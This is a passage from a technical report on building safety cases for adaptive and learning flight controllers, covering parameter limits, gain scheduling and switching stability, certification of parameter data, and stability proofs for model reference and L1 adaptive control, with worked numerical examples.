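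*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of nonlinear plants, but only while the unmodelled part stays below a threshold that depends on the model's fixed bounds. The theorem can cover neural-network models whose weights stay in a bounded set, although limiting the weights is not the same as limiting what the network computes. A safety case that relies on the theorem has to include evidence that the unmodelled part is below the threshold.

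### Choosing the set

The two ends of Θ usually come from different evidence. In the example, the lower limit of 3 comes from the plant, because the largest expected a is 2 and the engineers want the gain to exceed it by at least 1. The upper limit should come from the delay. If measurements show that the delay never exceeds 0.2 seconds, the gain has to stay below 6.6. A limit of 6 would leave a little room, since a fixed gain of 6 tolerates a delay of about 0.22 seconds. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, even a gain of 3 would be too high, so there would be no acceptable range and the team would need faster hardware or a different controller.

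In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) choose limits in this way for a well-known counterexample that Rohrs and colleagues published in 1985. The ideal gain has a magnitude of only 1, and the unmodelled dynamics make the system unstable at fixed gains beyond about 17. They set the limit at 16.7. In one simulation, the gain took about 23 minutes to reach the edge of its range, after which the system stayed bounded. Without the limit, the system became unstable, but a 20-minute test would not have shown the difference.

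Their proof uses a strip just inside the limit that is 4.57 × 10^−8 wide, about 40 times narrower than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size. Engineers who implemented the controller with 32-bit numbers would have to show separately that the guarantee still holds after rounding.

A wider set weakens the guarantee, because the proof has to hold for the worst setting. If the lower limit in the example were 2.1 instead of 3, the guaranteed reduction in a deviation would drop from 63 to about 10 per cent a second. At 1.9, there would be no proof. Raising the upper limit reduces the delay that the loop can tolerate.

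A narrow set makes the proof easier, but the plant may need a gain outside it. Suppose the engineers allow only gains from 3 to 4, and damage to the aircraft then raises a to 5. Even at the upper limit, the deviation doubles about every 0.7 seconds, while a gain of 8 would bring it under control. Nguyen likewise writes that bounding the parameters makes the controller more robust but worse at following commands, and that stability can still fail if the plant changes substantially.

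If damage can reverse the effect of a command, no fixed gain works, and neither does a single permitted range of gains. The controller needs a positive gain before the damage and a negative one after it. Projection requires a convex set, which contains every point between any two of its members, so a set containing both gains would also contain zero. At zero gain, a plant with a = 2 diverges.

As with the cruise control, the same argument would also cover a fixed gain, because if every gain from 3 to 8 is safe for every plant in the assumed range, so is a constant 5.5. To argue that adaptation makes the system safer, the engineers have to either prove that the adaptation law finds a gain suited to the plant it is actually controlling or narrow the assumed range with data gathered in operation.

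### When the parameters act together

Limiting each parameter separately does not necessarily keep their combined effect within safe bounds. Suppose the gain in the example is the product of two adapted parameters, k = k₁k₂, each between 1.6 and 3, and the delay is 0.2 seconds. If the engineers vary one parameter while holding the other at 2, the product runs from 3.2 to 6 and the loop is stable throughout. But if both parameters reach 3, which is still within their ranges, the product is 9, well above the limit of 6.6.

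The designer can reveal the problem by testing all the corners of the square of possible values, and can then add a joint limit such as k₁k₂ ≤ 6. However, the region within that limit is not convex, because (2, 3) and (3, 2) satisfy the limit but their midpoint, (2.5, 2.5), has a product of 6.25. For projection, the designer could use the smaller region k₁ + k₂ ≤ 4.89, in which the product never exceeds 6. This is safe but excludes some usable settings, including (2, 3).

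In their 2017 design, Hussain and colleagues have to choose the limits jointly for another reason. The limit on one key parameter must be large enough to dominate the combined effect of the others, so widening the limits on the others can require widening this one too. Wider limits reduce the delay the proof can cover.

### What the FAA study says about three uses of adaptation

How much protection a range gives depends on what the controller does with the parameter. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss three cases.

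In the first case, the system estimates a parameter to improve efficiency. For instance, an aircraft might estimate its drag to choose an economical cruising speed. According to the study, this raises little safety concern if engineers can establish a safe range for the parameter. A value outside the range indicates that the adaptation is not converging, and a monitor can then replace it with a fixed value, such as the midpoint. The engineers also have to show that the sudden jump to the fixed value is safe.

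Projection keeps a parameter within its range, so a monitor that waits for the parameter to leave that range will never react. The monitor has to watch the value that the adaptation law computed before projection, or how long the parameter has stayed at its limit.

In the second case, the parameter is an estimate that feeds a control law, an arrangement engineers call indirect adaptive control. An error can weaken the control system even when the estimate is within its permitted range. Suppose the controller in the example estimates a and sets k to 4 more than the estimate. If a is 2 and the estimate is correct, the gain is 6, and the loop stays stable until a rises to 6. If the estimate is −1, which is also permitted, the gain is 3, and the loop fails once a reaches 3. The error has cut the reserve by three-quarters, from 4 to 1, although every value is still within its range. Reverting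 to a midpoint is also riskier in this case, because a jump in the estimate changes the control law at once.

The third case is direct adaptation, in which the system adjusts the controller's own parameters according to how the plant responds. According to the study, this should bring the greatest benefit, since it may be the only way to stay stable when the plant changes far beyond what the designers assumed. But it may be impossible to establish a range for the parameters or a baseline to return to. The safety argument may then depend entirely on mathematical evidence produced before the system enters service.

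The gain in the example is also adapted directly, but it has a range because the engineers know the limits of a and of the delay. The difficulty therefore comes from a plant that nobody can bound, such as an aircraft with unknown damage, rather than from direct adaptation itself. The study also recommends that every learned parameter have a "known and verifiable range", which engineers may be unable to establish for a controller of such a plant.

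## Gain schedules and pre-verified controller sets

If engineers cannot establish a safe range for a learned parameter, they can restrict the controller to settings they have already checked. A gain schedule does this with a fixed table, and a learned selector can do it with a list of complete controllers. Engineers still have to show that moving between settings is safe.

### How engineers build a schedule

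*Gain Scheduling*, a Lund University lecture by Bernhardsson and Åström, describes the usual procedure. Engineers pick measured quantities that reflect changes in the plant, such as Mach number and altitude. They design a linear controller at each of several operating points, called design points. Between those points the software uses the nearest design or interpolates, and the engineers check the result, mostly by simulation.

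Suppose the cruise control's b, the speed gained per point of throttle, is 0.1 at 40 km/h and 0.04 at 120 km/h. The ideal gains at these design points are 10 and 25, so linear interpolation gives 17.5 at 80 km/h. If a turbocharger cuts in near 80 km/h and raises b to 0.12 there, that gain multiplies the error by −1.1 every second, even though the gains at both design points are ideal. Jacklin writes that a fine enough grid can handle virtually any predefined set of flight conditions. Engineers need a bound on how much the plant changes between neighbouring points to know how fine the grid must be.

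With a fixed gain table, engineers can predict to some degree how the system will perform in any given condition. At each design point, they can calculate the usual stability margins and then vary the model to see how much mismatch the design tolerates. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that to predict how an adaptive controller will perform, engineers would also need its learning history.

That reasoning covers each entry separately. Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, point out that the complete schedule may have none of the good properties of its local designs, not even stability. Schedules work in jet engines, submarines and aircraft, but engineers typically infer the overall behaviour from extensive simulations, which don't guarantee it.

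### Safe controllers in an unsafe sequence

The lecture slides TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems* contain a compact example. Each matrix below describes the plant together with one controller, with a semicolon separating the rows:

A₁ = [−1 10; −100 −1]

A₂ = [−1 100; −10 −1]

Under either controller alone, the state (x₁, x₂) spirals in towards the origin, making about five loops and shrinking by 63 per cent each second. The loops are long ellipses, stretched along x₂ under A₁ and along x₁ under A₂.

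A quarter turn under A₁ takes the state from (1, 0) to (0, −3.0) in 0.05 seconds. A quarter turn under A₂ then takes it to (−9.1, 0). The state is nine times as large after 0.1 seconds, and it grows about 60,000-fold in half a second if the switching continues in the same way.

Shamma and Athans explain that even in a stable system, a deviation may grow for a while before it decays, and that the system becomes unstable if each change of setting comes in time to start another phase of growth. A test of a single switch would miss this, because the state always decays eventually after one switch between A₁ and A₂, in either direction.

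Gradual changes can also destabilize a system that is stable at every fixed operating point. MathWorks' *Gain-Scheduled LQG Controller* reproduces a 1992 example by Shamma and Athans, in which the plant behaves like a lightly damped spring of stiffness 1 + p/2, with p between −1 and 1. At every fixed p, the controlled system reaches a new target in less than a second without overshoot. When p follows cos(2t), the system becomes unstable with the same controller. Bernhardsson and Åström add that the open-loop system is also unstable under this variation, which no analysis at fixed p could reveal.

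MathWorks contrasts this with a slow variation, p = cos(0.02t), where the response looks fine. But that simulation lasts only 10 seconds, during which p falls from 1 to 0.98, so it hardly tests variation.

How engineers program the controller also affects what happens when the gain changes. A cruise control that adds up past errors to hold its speed on hills can store the sum and multiply it by the gain, or it can store the accumulated throttle command. At a fixed gain, the two programs behave identically. If the stored sum is 3 and the schedule raises the gain from 10 to 25, the first program jumps from 30 to 75 points of throttle while the second stays at 30. Shamma and Athans warn that this choice, which designers had traditionally ignored, could determine whether the system is stable. The safety case therefore has to cover the program as written as well as the design formulas.

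### Making the changes safe

If all the controllers shared a Lyapunov function, any switching would be safe. A₁ and A₂ cannot share one, because some sequences of switches between them diverge, so the safety case has to restrict the switching.

The traditional rule, which Shamma and Athans examine in *Gain Scheduling* (1992), is to "schedule on a slow variable." Their earlier analysis turns the rule into a theorem. Suppose that at every fixed setting a deviation never exceeds m·e^(−λt) times its starting size. The moving system is then stable if its matrix changes at a rate below

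λ² / (4 m ln m)

For a straight-line move from A₁ to A₂, m is √10 and λ is 1, so the limit is 0.069 per second. The two matrices are 90 apart in the usual matrix norm, so the move would have to take about 22 minutes. Shamma and Athans acknowledge that the condition can be conservative, because it does not depend on whether the growth phases line up.

A parameter-dependent Lyapunov function, which changes along with the setting, gives a far better answer here. Let s be the completed fraction of the move, from 0 at A₁ to 1 at A₂, and take

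V = (100 − 90s)x₁² + (10 + 90s)x₂²

At any fixed s, V falls at the rate 2V. Changing s adds at most 9|s'|V to the rate of change of V, so V keeps falling as long as s changes by less than 2/9 per second. The move then needs only 4.5 seconds. The plant and controllers are the same as before, so the remaining difference of almost 300-fold comes from the method of proof.

Both proofs need a limit on how fast the setting can change. An aircraft's inertia and engine power limit how fast its airspeed can change. Nothing physical limits how fast a learned program's output can change, so the software has to impose a limit. The engineers must also verify every setting between the design points, because the system now operates at those settings too.

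For abrupt switches, the usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, which keeps each controller active until the disturbance from the last switch dies down. Under A₁ the function V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² falls at the rate 2V₁, and under A₂ the function V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² falls at the rate 2V₂. At a switch, the new function can be up to 10 times as large as the old one, so the dwell time has to exceed ln(10)/2, or about 1.15 seconds. After 1.5 seconds, the new function is at most about half the old one's value at the switch, since 10·e^(−3) is about 0.5. The limit is almost exact, because switches about 1.142 seconds apart, at the worst points of the loop, still make the state grow by 0.9 per cent each time.

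*Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, by Hespanha and Morse, proved that switching among stable linear systems can also be safe if it is slow on average. This allows occasional bursts of switching, but the safety case has to limit their size. In the example, three extra switches in quick succession could multiply V by as much as 1,000 before it starts to fall. A dwell time proven safe as a minimum between switches also may not be safe as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, by Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), gives a counterexample for switched nonlinear systems.

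A long dwell time is also dangerous, because the plant may change and leave the wrong controller running until the next switch is allowed. If the trailer comes off while the cruise control's gain is 25, the error grows by half every second. An error of 2 km/h reaches 6.75 km/h in three seconds and 10.1 km/h in four, which is beyond the 9 km/h limit even without a hill. The dwell time must therefore be long enough for the switching proof to hold but short enough to respond to changes in the plant. Delays narrow the choice further. The stability result in Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* requires upper limits on the delays in both the measurements and the switching signal, as well as a lower limit on the average dwell time.

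Instead of designing local controllers and repairing the joins afterwards, engineers can design for the whole range at once. Linear parameter-varying (LPV) control models the plant as

x' = A(θ)x + B(θ)u

where the controller can measure θ as it changes. Bernhardsson and Åström present a 1995 method by Apkarian and Gahinet that searches for a controller and a proof together. If the search succeeds, the loop is stable for every path of θ within a stated bound, however fast θ moves. As with a common Lyapunov function, a failed search does not rule out a safe design. The safety case also needs evidence that the LPV model describes the real plant and that the measured θ is accurate. An error in a learned estimate of θ would undermine the proof as surely as a faulty sensor would.

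### When learning chooses among verified controllers

Suppose a learned program switches among 40 controllers, each verified on its own. There are 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered switches, and a simulator could test them all in 26 hours at one minute each. But some pairs of controllers are dangerous only when the program alternates between them at the wrong moments, and there are about 3 × 10^17 sequences of ten switches, even before counting the possible timings.

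Checking every repeating switching pattern is not enough to prove in general that a system is stable. Morris (2025) proved this in *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*, using a system with four state variables and four settings. The system combines two smaller ones, each of which avoids dying away only if the switching matches its own rhythm. The ratio of the two rhythms is irrational, so no repeating pattern can match both, and the state dies away under every such pattern. A pattern that never exactly repeats can match both and keep the state from dying away. This example is unlikely to cause an accident, because the state stays bounded and a little extra damping would make the system stable.

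Proving what a learned selector will choose would be hard, but engineers can put a small conventional program between the selector and the controllers and verify that instead. This program must accept only controllers on the list, because a blend of two verified controllers is itself unverified. It must also check that the chosen controller was verified for the current condition, allowing for sensor error. When switching, it must enforce the dwell time and set the incoming controller's stored values so that the command does not jump.

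*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives a more flexible alternative to a timer. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, and the program may switch a controller back on only if that function is lower than when the controller was last switched off. This keeps deviations bounded, but proving that they die away requires a stronger condition. In the example, V₁ is 9 when A₁ hands over to A₂. A twentieth of a second later, the selector selects A₁ again, but V₁ is about 820, so the program blocks the switch. After another twentieth of a second under A₂, V₁ has dropped to 7.4 and the program allows the switch. For 40 controllers, the program stores only 40 numbers, but it also needs accurate measurements of the whole state and Lyapunov functions that remain valid for the real plant.

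Another option is hysteresis, which allows a switch only when another controller scores better than the current one by a clear margin. Hespanha and Morse showed that one form of hysteresis can make switching slow on average in a supervisory control system, according to the abstract on SciSpace. To use that result, engineers would have to show that the learned selector's scores satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

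None of these rules ensures that the selector picks a suitable controller. If speed and altitude determine which controllers are suitable, the conventional program can check the choice against a table, and the selector has a choice only where several verified regions overlap. If the controllers are meant for different kinds of damage, there may be no sensor that can confirm the choice. For example, a controller with a gain of −10, meant for a car whose throttle response is reversed, would double the error every second in the undamaged car, where b = 0.1. Without a sensor to confirm the choice, the safety case has to show that the selector recognises the damage correctly and soon enough, which is a claim about what the selector has learned.

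### Schedules as certified data

Aviation's standard for airborne software, DO-178C, already has rules for tables that affect what software does, which it calls parameter data items. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), a user group for the standard, explains how the two main objectives differ. Developers have to show that the file has the required structure and that each element has the correct value and is consistent with the others. For the three most critical software levels, A to C, they also need evidence that verification covered every element.

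Parameter values do not always have to exist when the software is certified. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) describes an engine controller for which each pressure sensor needs its own correction map. A sensor error can make the engine flame out, so the software is level A. Certification covers the map's size and permitted ranges, and the manufacturer later fills in each map and checks it in the acceptance test. There could be thousands of maps, far too many to prepare in advance.

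This is the nearest precedent for a learned schedule because it separates approval of the structure from approval of the values. But an approved process still checks each map before use. The forum also warns that errors in the data that match a flight control system to an individual aircraft could affect safety even when the values are within the valid range. A range check alone would not be enough for a learned schedule either.

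| What the data rules require | Learned table, then frozen | Neural network, then frozen | Table that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and ranges defined in advance | Met | Met | Met if software enforces the ranges |
| Each value shown to be correct | Met if each entry passes the checks for a hand-made one | Not met for individual weights | Not met for values learned later |
| Every element covered in verification | Met | Doubtful, because tests exercise the weights together | Not met for values learned later |
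| New verification after a change | Met | Met | Not met without a check before each update takes effect |

The simplest way to satisfy the rules is to let a learning program propose the gains, store them in an ordinary table and verify the table. This becomes impractical when a schedule depends on many measurements. If each measurement has 50 levels, a table needs 2,500 entries for two measurements and 6.25 million for four. The fuel gauge in the FAA study used a network partly because its table needed so much memory. For such frozen networks, Wilkinson and colleagues ask for sound training data, independent verification data, an argument that covers the whole range of inputs, and proof that learning is switched off.

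Other industries have similar rules. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional-safety standard, has an annex on data-driven systems that adjusts the work to how much freedom the data allow. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, treats engine maps and similar tables as calibration data. It requires developers to specify the data's valid ranges and known dependencies, and to protect safety-related values against unintended changes. A frozen learned schedule can meet those requirements. If the schedule keeps learning, the protection also has to distinguish a legitimate update from corrupted memory.

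Automatic checking could, in principle, bring a continually learning schedule closer to meeting the aviation rules. According to the forum, a tool that fills in a parameter file needs formal qualification if nobody verifies its output, and so does a tool that automates the verification. By analogy, an aircraft could carry a qualified checker that tests each proposed table and keeps the old one if the test fails. The checker would have to establish that both the new entries and the change from the old table are safe. That might be feasible for a table updated once a flight, but a controller that updates 50 times a second would leave only 20 milliseconds for each proof.

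## Proofs about the adaptation law

Engineers can try to prove properties of the rule that produces the updates instead of checking each update as it arrives. Such a proof covers every setting the controller will reach, even if nobody can list or bound those settings. The best-known proofs concern model reference adaptive control (MRAC), in which the controller adjusts itself until the plant behaves like a model chosen by the designer.

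### How model reference adaptive control works

Take the plant x' = ax + u again, where engineers know only that a lies between −1 and 2. The designer first writes down how x should respond to a command r:

xₘ' = −4xₘ + 4r

This reference model runs in software alongside the plant. The controller applies

u = −kx + 4r

If k were equal to a + 4, the plant would behave exactly like the model. Call this ideal gain k*. For a = 2 it is 6, but nobody knows a, so the controller starts from a guess and corrects it using the tracking error e = x − xₘ:

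k' = γex

The constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. When x is positive and above the model's value, k rises and pulls x back harder. When x is positive but below the model's value, k falls.

To prove that this works, subtract the model from the plant, which gives e' = −4e − (k − k*)x. Then combine the tracking error and the parameter error in one Lyapunov function:

V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

V' = −4e² − (k − k*)ex + (k − k*)ex = −4e²

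The designer chose the update rule so that the last two terms cancel. V therefore never rises, so e and k stay bounded. The total of 4e² over all time cannot exceed the starting value of V. Since e changes at a bounded rate, it must tend to zero.

*Adaptive Control* (2024) dates the first design of this type to 1966. Full stability proofs for the discrete-time versions, which suit digital computers, came only at the end of the 1970s and held under ideal conditions.

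### What the proof leaves open

The proof does not show that k reaches k*. With a = 2, γ = 10, no command, and a plant that starts at x = 1 with k = 3, the deviation decays to zero and k stops at 5.3, because there is no error left to learn from. Nguyen writes that no analytical or formal method exists for verifying that parameters converge to the correct solution within a given time.

The proof also does not guarantee an acceptable transient. If e starts at 0 and k at 3, V starts at 9/20 = 0.45. The proof then allows errors of up to 0.95, almost as large as a command of 1. Raising γ to 1,000 reduces this bound to 0.095, which strongly tempts designers to make adaptation fast.

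The same calculation allows k to go as high as 9, well above the earlier limit of 6.6 for a delay of 0.2 seconds.

### How noise moves the gain

Suppose the aircraft is flying steadily with no command. The controller has only a measurement y, which is x plus sensor noise of 0.05 rms (root mean square, a measure of its typical size). The reference model's output is zero, so the update rule becomes

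k' = γy²

A square is never negative, so the noise can only raise the gain. With γ = 10, it raises k by about 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 per second, which takes k from 3 to 8 in about 200 seconds. With the 0.2-second delay, the loop becomes unstable after about 144 seconds, although nothing has happened to the aircraft. Engineers call this parameter drift. At γ = 1,000, the same noise would take k from 3 to 8 in two seconds.

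A large enough command stops the drift. If r is 1 and the gain k is above 6, x settles slightly below 1, and the rule pushes k back down. This push balances the effect of the noise when k is about 6.01. A constant command below 0.1, which is twice the noise level, is too weak to stop the drift at any gain.

The general requirement is persistent excitation. Let w be the list of signals that the adapted parameters multiply. These signals are persistently exciting if there are fixed positive numbers T and α such that

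∫ w wᵀ dt ⪰ αI over every time window of length T

With one parameter, this means x² must add up to at least α in every window. With several parameters, the signals must also vary independently enough to distinguish one parameter's effect from another's, which may not happen during steady cruise.

### Rohrs's counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how badly the standard designs could fail. Their designer believes that the plant is y' = −y + 2u. In reality, the command first passes through a well-damped lag that dies out about 15 times faster than the plant responds. The full plant, in the usual transfer-function notation, is

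2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the controller adapts two gains in u = k_y·y + k_r·r. Without the lag, the ideal values would be k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. The simulations start at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, where the loop is stable, with both adaptation gains set to 1.

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
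| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability in 20 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable within 560 seconds |
| 0 | 3 | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable within 1,120 seconds |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant delays a sine wave by half a cycle, so a correction arrives with the wrong sign and reinforces the error. Drift causes the slower failures. The adaptation law multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the products. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, with amplitudes p and q and a phase difference φ, the product has a constant part of ½pq cos φ. The sum then grows in proportion to time, however small the disturbance is.

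A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. In the scalar example, halving the sensor noise likewise lengthens the time to failure from 200 seconds to 800.

In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström gave a different explanation. A constant command can determine only one parameter, but this controller adapts two. In the simulated plant, any pair with k_r = 0.5 − k_y gives the right steady output. The gains can therefore drift along this line from k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 towards k_y = −17 and k_r = 17.5, where the neglected lag makes the loop unstable. Åström recommended a command that varies slowly enough to avoid exciting the lag and strongly enough to outweigh the disturbances. If the aircraft's normal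 commands don't do this, the controller can follow the rule "don't fit a model to bad data" by adding test signals or stopping adaptation.

Excitation does not fully solve the problem, however. Rohrs and colleagues point out that the inputs that destabilised their system were exciting by the usual measure, and that even a well-excited system may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error. A promise about future commands is also hard to use as evidence in a safety case, because pilots and weather determine most of the controller's inputs.

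In an earlier version with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that these algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other control methods. By 1985, they allowed an exception where a switch to a known stable backup controller, or some other "safety net", could guarantee stability.

### Dead zones, leakage and projection

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) divides the responses to these problems into those that rely on persistent excitation and those that modify the adaptation law. Some of the original proof's guarantees no longer hold under the modified laws.

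A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small. In the scalar example with normally distributed noise, a threshold of 0.15, three times the noise level, slows the drift so that going from 3 to 8 takes almost two hours. The drift continues because the noise occasionally exceeds 0.15. It stops only if the threshold exceeds the largest disturbance, so engineers must know the size of that disturbance in advance. The controller also no longer learns from errors below the threshold, so they may persist.

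Leakage pulls the gain back towards a preset value k₀:

k' = γy² − σ(k − k₀)

With σ = 0.1 and k₀ = 5, the noise raises the gain only to 5.25. But if damage raises a to 6, the plant needs a higher gain, which the leakage keeps pulling down, so the deviation settles at 0.1 instead of zero, even without noise.

A poor choice of k₀ can cause bursting, in which long quiet periods end in sudden large errors. Suppose k₀ is 0, a is 2, and the plant starts at x = 1 and k = 3 without noise. The gain rises to about 5 and the deviation dies away in a second or two. Leakage then lowers the gain below 2 after about 10 seconds, which makes the loop unstable. The deviation is so small by then that it takes another 15 seconds to become visible, so a 20-second test would miss the first burst. The deviation then jumps to almost 0.5 and drives the gain up again. Later bursts are weaker, and x finally settles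 at 0.14 or −0.14.

Bursting can also happen without leakage. In designs that can lower a gain as well as raise it, noise can make the gain drift into an unstable region. The resulting oscillation provides enough excitation to correct the gain, but the drift starts again when the oscillation dies out.

Projection stops the drift at the edge of Θ but does not bring the gain back. If the upper limit is 6, the noise raises k from 3 to 6 in two minutes and keeps it there until a command moves it. The safety case should therefore treat the highest permitted gain as a normal operating condition.

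The strongest results against neglected dynamics also use projection. Hussain and colleagues, whose limits for Rohrs's plant were discussed earlier, prove boundedness for a class of scalar plants under any command. Most earlier answers to Rohrs's counterexample were qualitative or held only near the intended operating point. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, addresses linear plants whose states are all measured.

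### L1 adaptive control and its critics

Fast adaptation tightens the bound on the transient, but it also speeds up drift and, as Nguyen warns, reduces the delay the loop can tolerate. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) presents a design intended to combine fast adaptation with guaranteed robustness. The "L1" refers to a norm used in the design's proofs.

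In the scalar example, an L1 controller compares the plant with a software predictor and uses the difference to update θ̂, its estimate of the ideal gain k*. Instead of applying −θ̂x directly, it passes this command through a low-pass filter:

u' = −c(u + θ̂x)

The estimate can change quickly, but the filter keeps the fastest changes from reaching the actuators. Engineers choose c for robustness and then make γ as large as the computer can handle.

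Ortega and Panteley, in *L1–“Adaptive” Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*, argue that the adaptation is unnecessary. Their argument is short in the scalar case. The plant equation implies that u + k*x equals x' + 4x, so the control law becomes

u' = −c(x' + 4x) − c(θ̂ − k*)x

Integrating the first term gives u = −cx − 4c∫x dt. This is an ordinary proportional-integral (PI) controller, which responds to the current error and the accumulated past error. Its gains don't depend on the unknown a. Ortega and Panteley prove that the second term decays if the signals stay bounded, and that the L1 controller can stabilise only plants that the PI controller also stabilises. In the example, the PI controller stabilises the plant for every a from −1 to 2 if c exceeds 2.

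Other work supports part of this criticism. *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014) quotes an earlier abstract on the method as stating that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller." *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers* (2014) finds that the loop is linear when MRAC or L1 controllers adapt only to an input disturbance, so "adaptive" may be the wrong word.

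*L1-Adaptive Control* compares the design with standard MRAC on a simple plant and finds that the filter worsens the bounds on performance and robustness. It also warns that very high adaptation gains can cause numerical instability. In the scalar example with γ = 10,000 and x near 1, the simplest numerical method is unstable unless the computer updates the estimate more than 2,500 times a second.

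In *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, the developers respond to the comparison with PI control. The integral gain in a PI controller governs the trade-off between performance and robustness. The L1 version uses the filter to manage that trade-off, so the integral gain can be very high and compensate for rapid changes. The developers also cite flights of a NASA subscale transport aircraft, in which one set of control parameters kept the aircraft safe as its speed dropped from 80 to 40 knots, including flight beyond the stall. They acknowledge that choosing the best filter is an open problem.

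The two sides are partly discussing different situations. Ortega and Panteley's proof covers plants with constant unknown parameters, whereas the developers emphasise rapid changes, during which the second term need not be small. Successful flights do not settle the dispute unless the matching PI controller flies the same manoeuvres, so a team proposing an L1 controller should make that comparison. If the PI controller does as well, it is much easier to assure, because standard methods give its margins. For example, with c = 6 and a = 2, it tolerates a delay of about 0.11 seconds.

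### Automated verification of a neural-network controller

Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, used a computer to search for Lyapunov functions for a neural-network flight controller. The design follows a method that formed the basis of the one NASA flew on a modified F-15. A conventional PI controller handles roll, pitch and yaw, and a network adds a correction for damage. The three axes separate, and each follows

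xₑ' = −Kₚxₑ − Kᵢz + m

Here xₑ is the difference between the desired and actual rotation rates, z is that difference accumulated over time, and m is the mismatch between the network's correction and the effect of the damage.

Tiwari fixed the form of the Lyapunov function as V = xₑ² + bz² and used a tool called QEPCAD to search for suitable numbers. QEPCAD can decide whether there are values that make a polynomial statement true for all values of the other variables. It returned b = 10 and supported the result that if m² never exceeds 1, then xₑ² always eventually falls to 1 or below. This holds for any network weights and any type of damage that keep m² within that bound.

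The advantage of this method is that anyone can check the answer by hand. The rate of change of V is

V' = −2Kₚxₑ² + 2(b − Kᵢ)xₑz + 2xₑm

Since z can be arbitrarily large, the middle term must vanish, which requires b = Kᵢ. The paper's gains give Kᵢ = 12.25, 6.25 and 4 on the three axes, so b = 10 is wrong for all of them. Setting b to Kᵢ on each axis repairs the proof.

"Always eventually" also requires only that the error keep returning below the limit, so a growing oscillation that kept passing through zero would satisfy it. Standard linear theory rules out such growth in this model, because the PI loop is stable and m is bounded.

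Before this work appeared, Rushby had pointed to Tiwari's techniques as a way to prove that a controller works for any learned values, so that learning would affect performance but not safety. The first result achieves only part of this. It doesn't use the network's update law, but it assumes that m stays small, which might not hold if the network is badly trained.

A separate analysis that includes the update law shows that the weights stay bounded if the damage and the network's basis functions (the signals that the weights multiply) are unknown but constant. Tiwari considers constant damage reasonable but calls constant basis functions a strong assumption. In flight, these functions can depend on the aircraft's motion and commands, which keep changing.

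Tiwari also examined recursive least squares, a common method for estimating a plant's parameters, and found a case where it learned almost nothing. The estimate started at zero, and the inputs made the true output zero too, so there was no error to learn from. With random fluctuations of 0.1 per cent in the inputs, the estimate was still 10 per cent off after 10,000 updates. Nearly the same situation occurred in the model of a hybrid adaptive flight controller, where multiplying the data by a large constant improved convergence.

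These models are small. The analysis with the update law reduces to a cubic polynomial for each axis, and Tiwari reports that even five variables can be too many for automated tools. More recent theorems, such as the 2026 result for nonlinear stochastic systems, cover much larger classes of plants but still need assumptions about what the model leaves out.

### Using the proof in a safety case

A proof about the adaptation law can support the claim that the controller will correct its tracking error without anyone having tested each gain. The safety case has to justify the proof's assumptions separately. For the scalar MRAC example, they include the following:

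| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's a is constant | A jump from −1 to 2 can add 0.45 to V and allow a new error of up to 0.95 | Limits on how far and how often the plant changes |
| A command never reverses its effect | The rule keeps raising a gain that makes the error worse | Analysis of the faults and damage that could cause reversal |
| Commands take effect at once and in full | Delay makes high gains unstable, and a saturated actuator cannot deliver the correction | Measured delays and actuator limits |
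| Measurements are exact | The gain drifts | Noise and disturbance data, and a proof for the modified law |
| The update runs continuously | Large steps can make the estimate unstable | Discrete-time analysis and timing tests |

Small violations of these assumptions may be harmless, but the proof does not show how small they have to be. Nguyen notes that standard Lyapunov theory cannot predict how close a system is to instability. The delay limits used here came from a separate calculation.

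If engineers can bound both the plant and the gain, the earlier check of every gain from 3 to 8 supports the safety claim, and only the performance claim needs the MRAC proof. Without those bounds, the safety claim depends on the adaptation law, and a mistake in any row of the table could invalidate that claim.

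## Adaptation inside a neural network

The proofs so far covered controllers that adapt one or two gains. A neural-network controller can have thousands of weights, but often only a small part of it changes during operation, and in many recent designs no weights change. Engineers therefore have to bound different things depending on where in the controller the adaptation takes place.

### A few coefficients on fixed features

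O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, built a controller that keeps a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, on its path in wind. Wind adds a force f that the drone's model leaves out. The controller approximates it as

f ≈ φ(x)a

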